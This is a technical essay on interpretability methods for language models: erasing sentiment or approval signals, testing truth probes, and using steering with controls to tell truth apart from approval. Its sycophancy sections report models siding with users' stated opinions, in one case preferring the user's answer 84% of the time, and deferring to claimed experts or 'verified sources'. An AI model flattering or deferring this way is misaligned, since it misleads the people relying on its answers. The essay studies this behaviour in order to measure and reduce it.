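An eraser removes only what its labels capture. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a sentiment direction lies within the space spanned by eight emotion directions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear. They used two small Qwen models, and took the emotion directions from one collection of labelled texts and the sentiment direction from tweets or film reviews.

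If d is the sentiment direction and d_E is the part of it inside the emotion space, coverage is

|d_E|² / |d|².

Coverage ranged from 40.5% to 66.9%, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. Emotion and sentiment overlap heavily, but removing the emotion directions would still leave between a third and three fifths of the sentiment direction's squared length. So a researcher who wants to erase sentiment needs labels for sentiment itself, preferably on statements like those in the truth dataset.

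Sentiment can also survive in a form that linear probes miss. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, looked for such leftovers in 13 language models after erasing sycophancy, gender or safety. They trained a small neural network to predict the erased property from the remaining activations. After LEACE, the network was on average 19.0 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, so the leftovers came from gender and safety.

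MANCE repeatedly trains a neural network to detect the unwanted property and moves each activation in a direction that makes detection harder. To limit damage to other information, it moves activations only along directions in which similar, unaltered activations vary. Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced the network's advantage from 19.0 points to 0.7, while the accuracy of a probe for a second property, such as profession, fell by at most 5 points.

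MANCE has no mathematical guarantee, and a different network might recover more of the erased information. Avitan and colleagues stopped at the point with the least leakage that kept damage to the second property within a limit. In a truth experiment, the second property should not be truth, because stopping before the truth probe got worse would guarantee the finding that truth survives.

Nonlinear erasure can also remove useful information when that information is correlated with the unwanted property. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) track this loss as their nonlinear eraser removes more of the unwanted property. They find that less useful information is lost for the same amount of erasure in more capable models, whose representations keep different properties further apart.

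### What the results would mean

No published study appears to have erased sentiment or approval and then trained a truth probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead erased one kind of truth to test the others. The table shows what an experiment on approval should find if the data are balanced and the signals are linear.

| What the activations contain | Truth probe on approved items, before erasure | Truth probe after erasing approval | Approval probe after erasing truth |
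|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and approval on separate axes | Works | Works | Works |
| Truth only | Works | Works | Chance |
| Approval only | Chance | Chance | Works |
| Truth and approval added together on one axis | Works | Chance | Chance |

A truth probe might therefore fall to chance after erasure either because the model doesn't represent truth or because it represents truth and approval on one axis, as Lu, Song and Wang claim. The first column helps separate these cases because approval is constant there. If the axis carries t + ks, approved truths score k + 1 and approved falsehoods k − 1, so a probe can still tell them apart.

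If the truth probe works in all four cells after erasure, the model has a truth-related signal that does not depend on linearly encoded approval. That would count against the single-axis claim, but it would not show that the signal is a belief. The model might not use the signal, or the signal might still track some other property, such as likelihood.

Three controls would make these results easier to trust.

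Any change to the activations might harm a probe, so the experiment should include a control that erases the same number of random directions as the real eraser. The size of the change matters too. When Khan and colleagues removed the emotion space from the smaller Qwen model, its accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random spaces with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion space contained about six times as much of the activations' squared length as the random spaces did. When they removed only enough of it to match the random change, the extra loss was 2.4 points. Another control is to fit the eraser on shuffled labels, as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) does. In that study, an erased property became readable again in later layers, so researchers should train the truth probe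 at the layer where they erased approval, or erase approval at every layer.

**Erasing truth and probing for approval** gives the last column of the table. If probes can still detect approval after truth is erased, but can't detect truth after approval is erased, a single shared axis can't explain the results. The control is informative only if the erasure removes truth. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a method that learns which direction to remove brought probes for the correctness of answers down to chance in all five models, while such probes still had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of INLP.

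Researchers should train a small neural network to predict approval from the erased activations, separately for true and false statements. If it succeeds, a linear truth probe may still be sound. Once the eraser has equalised the average activations of approved and disapproved statements with the same truth value, the linear probe's average score can't differ between them, though a neural-network truth probe's could. If the linear truth probe fails, researchers should train a second network to predict truth, since the activations may still encode it in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read.

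## Steering as a test of what a direction does

Even if a truth probe still works after a researcher erases approval, the model may not use the signal that the probe reads. Suppose a model stores truth twice, so that a true statement has the activation (1, 1) and a false one has (−1, −1), but the later layers use only the first number. A probe that reads the second number classifies every statement correctly, yet changing that number doesn't affect what the model writes. The probe's direction would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation.

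To test what a direction does, a researcher can add a multiple of it to the activations and see whether the model treats a false statement as true, or ablate it and see whether the model's judgments get worse. These tests can disagree. If the later layers used two directions that both carry truth, adding to either one would change the output, but ablating either one might change little because the other would still carry the truth. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

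Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B reads signals that the model does not use. They told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and broke its activations into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly each affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high in both changed the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Part of this gap is expected, because the researchers chose the features in the first group partly for their effect on the answer. The gap also shrank (to 12.2% against 8.5%) when they ranked features on half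 of the statements and tested them on the rest. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative, because it suggests that much of what the probe reads has little influence on the answer.

In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. The features could carry evidence of truth, as Tiwari and colleagues think, or they could just promote the word "True".

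### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark first identified which activations to change. They took a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto. Some of the replacements that shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE" were at the statement's last word and full stop. By that point the model has processed the whole claim but has not started to answer.

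They then steered these activations while LLaMA-2 models judged translations, such as the claim that the Spanish word "carne" means "meat", after seeing two labelled examples. They added a candidate truth direction when the claim was false and subtracted it when the claim was true. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The directions came from statements about cities or the sizes of numbers, so the translations tested whether they worked on a new subject.

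To measure the effect on false statements, let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The normalized indirect effect is

(D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

For example, if D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises D for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it raised D for false statements to the level for true ones. The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse.

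| Training data | Method | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
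| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Marks and Tegmark used four sets of true and false statements and two models, which makes eight conditions. Difference of means had the largest effect in seven of them, averaged over both kinds of change. All the methods classified the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy did not predict how well its direction would steer.

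The last two rows of the table are a control for likelihood. Their directions come from passages that a language model wrote, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The passages are not factual claims, yet the difference of means between the two groups moved the 13B model 70% of the way from rejecting false translations to accepting them. In the 70B model, it moved false translations further (0.68) than the direction from plain statements about cities did (0.58). However, probes trained on these passages are poor at detecting truth, and did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely.

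A direction can therefore change truth judgments without being a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood direction worked because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations, but they leave open why it worked so well. The truth directions usually had stronger effects, which is some evidence that the model uses more than likelihood.

Steering negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a better test. If a direction tracks how well two words go together, strengthening it should make the model more confident that "carne" means "meat", and so more likely to reject the claim that "carne" does not mean "meat". Strengthening a truth direction should make the model accept either claim. Strengthening a direction that only promotes the word "TRUE" would do the same, so the answer words also need to vary.

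### The best probe is not the best direction for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each value of λ, the direction is

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is the ordinary difference of means. As λ gets smaller, w increasingly discounts directions in which items of the same class vary a lot, like Marks and Tegmark's corrected difference of means.

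Stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. To test truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one. To test sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and measured the shift from negative to positive words.

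Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the ordinary difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to about 300 times larger than that. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

A probe can separate true statements from false ones well but steer the model weakly. Suppose true statements score 3 higher than false ones on one coordinate and 1 higher on another, and that the variance within each class is 9 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The best probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it is less noisy, and has an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.78 for the difference of means. But most of the difference between the classes lies along the first coordinate, which a push along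 the probe's direction hardly changes. The cosine between the two directions is 0.35, so if the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means, pushing along the probe's direction has about a third of the effect of an equally long push along the difference of means.

The sentiment results depended on whether the probe and the steering prompts used the same text. At first, the probe read long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and a closing phrase. With this mismatch, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions in between steered 27% to 56% better. When both used the same text, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models.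 In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing.

So neither test can validate the other. If a good probe's direction steers poorly, the model may still use truth along a different direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar case, in which a general truth direction classified well but made correct answers slightly less likely. And if a difference of means steers well, that doesn't show the model uses whatever a more accurate probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe's direction for steering without checking how well it steers.

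The difference of means also picks up approval when approval correlates with truth. In the earlier worked example, where the two correlate at 0.9, it points along u + 0.9k v. Steering just far enough to move a statement's representation from false to true also moves it nine tenths of the way from disapproved to approved, whatever k is. Unless the training data are balanced, the directions that steer best can therefore be the ones that mix the two properties most.

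### Checking true and false claims separately

A direction that makes a model less sycophantic might work by making it disagree with everything. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B towards roles such as a skeptic or a judge. Each role's direction is the difference between the model's average activation in that role and its activation as the default assistant. On philosophical questions where the user states an opinion, the unsteered model preferred the user's answer 84% of the time. The skeptic direction lowered this by 18.1 percentage points, almost as much as a direction built from examples of sycophancy (20.9 points).

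To test whether steering had only made the model contrary, the researchers gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. A model that denied everything would get all the true claims wrong. With the skeptic or judge direction, the model gave the correct facts on all 16, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate direction, it was right on 13, and the other three responses were unclear.

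Sixteen claims is a small sample. If steering had made the model deny a quarter of all true claims, it would still have had a 10% chance of getting all eight true claims in the test right. An AI reviewer graded the responses without being blinded to the direction that had produced each one, and many of the saved responses were cut off at 500 characters.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B along the direction from its average activation before agreement to its average before disagreement. The test covered 25 topics, with the user taking each side in turn and the model giving 20 responses per side. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, steering cut agreement by 89%. But it also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. With a more neutral prompt and weaker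 steering, agreement with these facts fell from 100% to 70%. Testing only the false sides would have missed this drop, because the model rejected nearly all of them before steering.

### A double dissociation between truth and approval

If steering along a truth direction changes a model's factual answers but not its approval, approval might simply be harder to change. Finding a second direction that changes approval more than factual answers addresses this possibility. Together, the two results form a double dissociation. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) uses this idea from cognitive neuroscience, where a double dissociation counts as evidence that two functions are partly separate.

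In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested two sources of endorsement this way. Their prompts attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. They found a direction for each kind of endorsement, and another that separates the model's default assistant persona from other roles. The table shows how much ablating each direction changed Qwen3.5-27B's share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

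| Direction ablated | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Each endorsement direction mainly affected its own kind of prompt, though neither was perfectly selective. Two other models showed the same pattern. In OLMo-2, ablating the persona direction alone reduced deference to the source about as much as ablating the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model. Their result also means that a model may represent more than one kind of endorsement, so researchers who steer endorsement should specify whose it is.

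The same design would work for truth and approval. The researcher would take both directions as differences of means from a balanced crossed dataset. The model would then read a claim such as "Smallpox kills thousands of people every year", which is false and unpleasant. The researcher would steer only at the end of the claim and use separate prompts for four measures:

- **Factual answer:** "Does smallpox still kill people?"
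- **Inference:** "Can countries safely stop vaccinating against smallpox?" A model that accepts the claim should answer no.
- **Approval:** a rating of what the claim describes, from 0 (very bad) to 9 (very good).
- **Tone:** how positive the model's short comment on the claim is, according to a grader who doesn't know which direction the researcher used.

| Direction added | Measure | Separate encodings | One shared axis | Bias towards "yes" |
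|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Factual answer | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes |
| Truth | Inference | Towards no | Towards no | Towards yes |
| Truth | Approval | Little change | Higher | Little change |
| Truth | Tone | Same or gloomier | Brighter | Little change |
| Approval | Factual answer | Little change | Towards yes | Towards yes |
| Approval | Inference | Little change | Towards no | Towards yes |
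| Approval | Approval | Higher | Higher | Little change |
| Approval | Tone | Brighter | Brighter | Little change |

An unpleasant falsehood is useful because the hypotheses lead to very different predictions about it. If truth and valence share an axis, making the deaths seem more real would also make them seem better. If they are encoded separately, a model that came to accept the claim might well write about it more gravely. Steering along the Valence-Assent Axis changed both factual answers and evaluations, but a general signal for favourable replies would do the same. In this test, such a signal would push the answers to both questions towards yes and raise the rating.

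Mixed results would also be informative. If the truth direction changes the factual answer but not the inference, it probably affects only how the model replies to a direct question. If the approval direction makes the tone more positive without changing the rating, it is closer to a direction for cheerful wording. If steering along the approval direction changes factual answers but steering along the truth direction doesn't change approval, the model may store the two separately, with approval still influencing its judgment of facts, as moral value influenced grammar ratings in *Value Entanglement*.

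To compare effects across measures, the researcher can divide each effect by the difference that steering is meant to imitate, as Marks and Tegmark did. For the rating, the divisor is the average difference between the ratings of approved and disapproved claims. The test should also include claims with the other three combinations of truth and approval, because a rating already near 9 can't rise much further.

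A change in the inference would not prove that the model believes the claim. People can reason from a premise they accept only for the sake of argument, and a steered model might do the same.

### Controls for the push itself

Steering with **random directions** shows how much effect any push would have. In Kelkar and colleagues' tests on Qwen, ten random directions lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by an average of 0.76, compared with 1.82 for the skeptic direction, though their effects varied widely. Part of the skeptic direction's effect may come simply from disturbing the model. It is useful to also test a direction computed from shuffled labels, because it tends to lie where real activations vary, while a random direction mostly doesn't. When Kumar and Chopra added such a direction on prompts without any endorsement, the model's answers stayed at their normal level.

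**Matched strength** matters because steering too strongly makes any model incoherent. Kelkar and colleagues' random control for the factual claims was ten times as strong as the role directions and produced only repetitive text, so it can't show what steering at an ordinary strength would do. Sadeghi and Becker's method of matching directions by their side effect on unrelated text is better, though they caution that directions matched this way may still disrupt the task unequally. Testing several strengths would show whether the pattern depends on the strength chosen.

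**Reversing the answer labels** exposes a bias towards one answer. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this control is necessary. The researchers trained directions so that adding one would make a model answer "Yes" to false statements, and ablating it would make the model answer "No" to true ones. In five models, ablating a single direction changed 98.6% to 100% of the correct "Yes" answers. But a direction that only promoted "Yes" would satisfy the same training objective. The training also penalised changes to the model's responses to general instructions, but this penalty would not rule out a bias that appears only in yes/no questions.

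Jayabahu found the same ambiguity when steering the Gemma model in the game with a secret bit. Steering along the direction from ally trials made the model more truthful when the bit was 1 and less truthful when it was 0, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. The direction could encode the bit or simply favour one answer.

Asking both "Is this claim true?" and "Is this claim false?" separates the two explanations. Let a be the change in the probability of "yes" on the first question and b the change on the second. Then

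effect on the claim = (a − b)/2 and bias towards "yes" = (a + b)/2.

If steering raises "yes" by 0.5 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, the effect on the claim is 0.1 and the bias towards "yes" is 0.4. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean towards "no" even without steering, whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement, so the researcher should measure both changes from the unsteered model's answers.

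Unrelated questions are too easy a control for this bias. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), adding directions for various concepts to Claude Opus 4.1 did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) largely replicates this in two other models, but also reports far more "yes" answers to absurd questions that are closer to the ones used in the main experiment. For the smallpox claim, a suitable control would be "Does smallpox kill a million people every day?" If the model has only come to accept the original claim, it should still answer "no".
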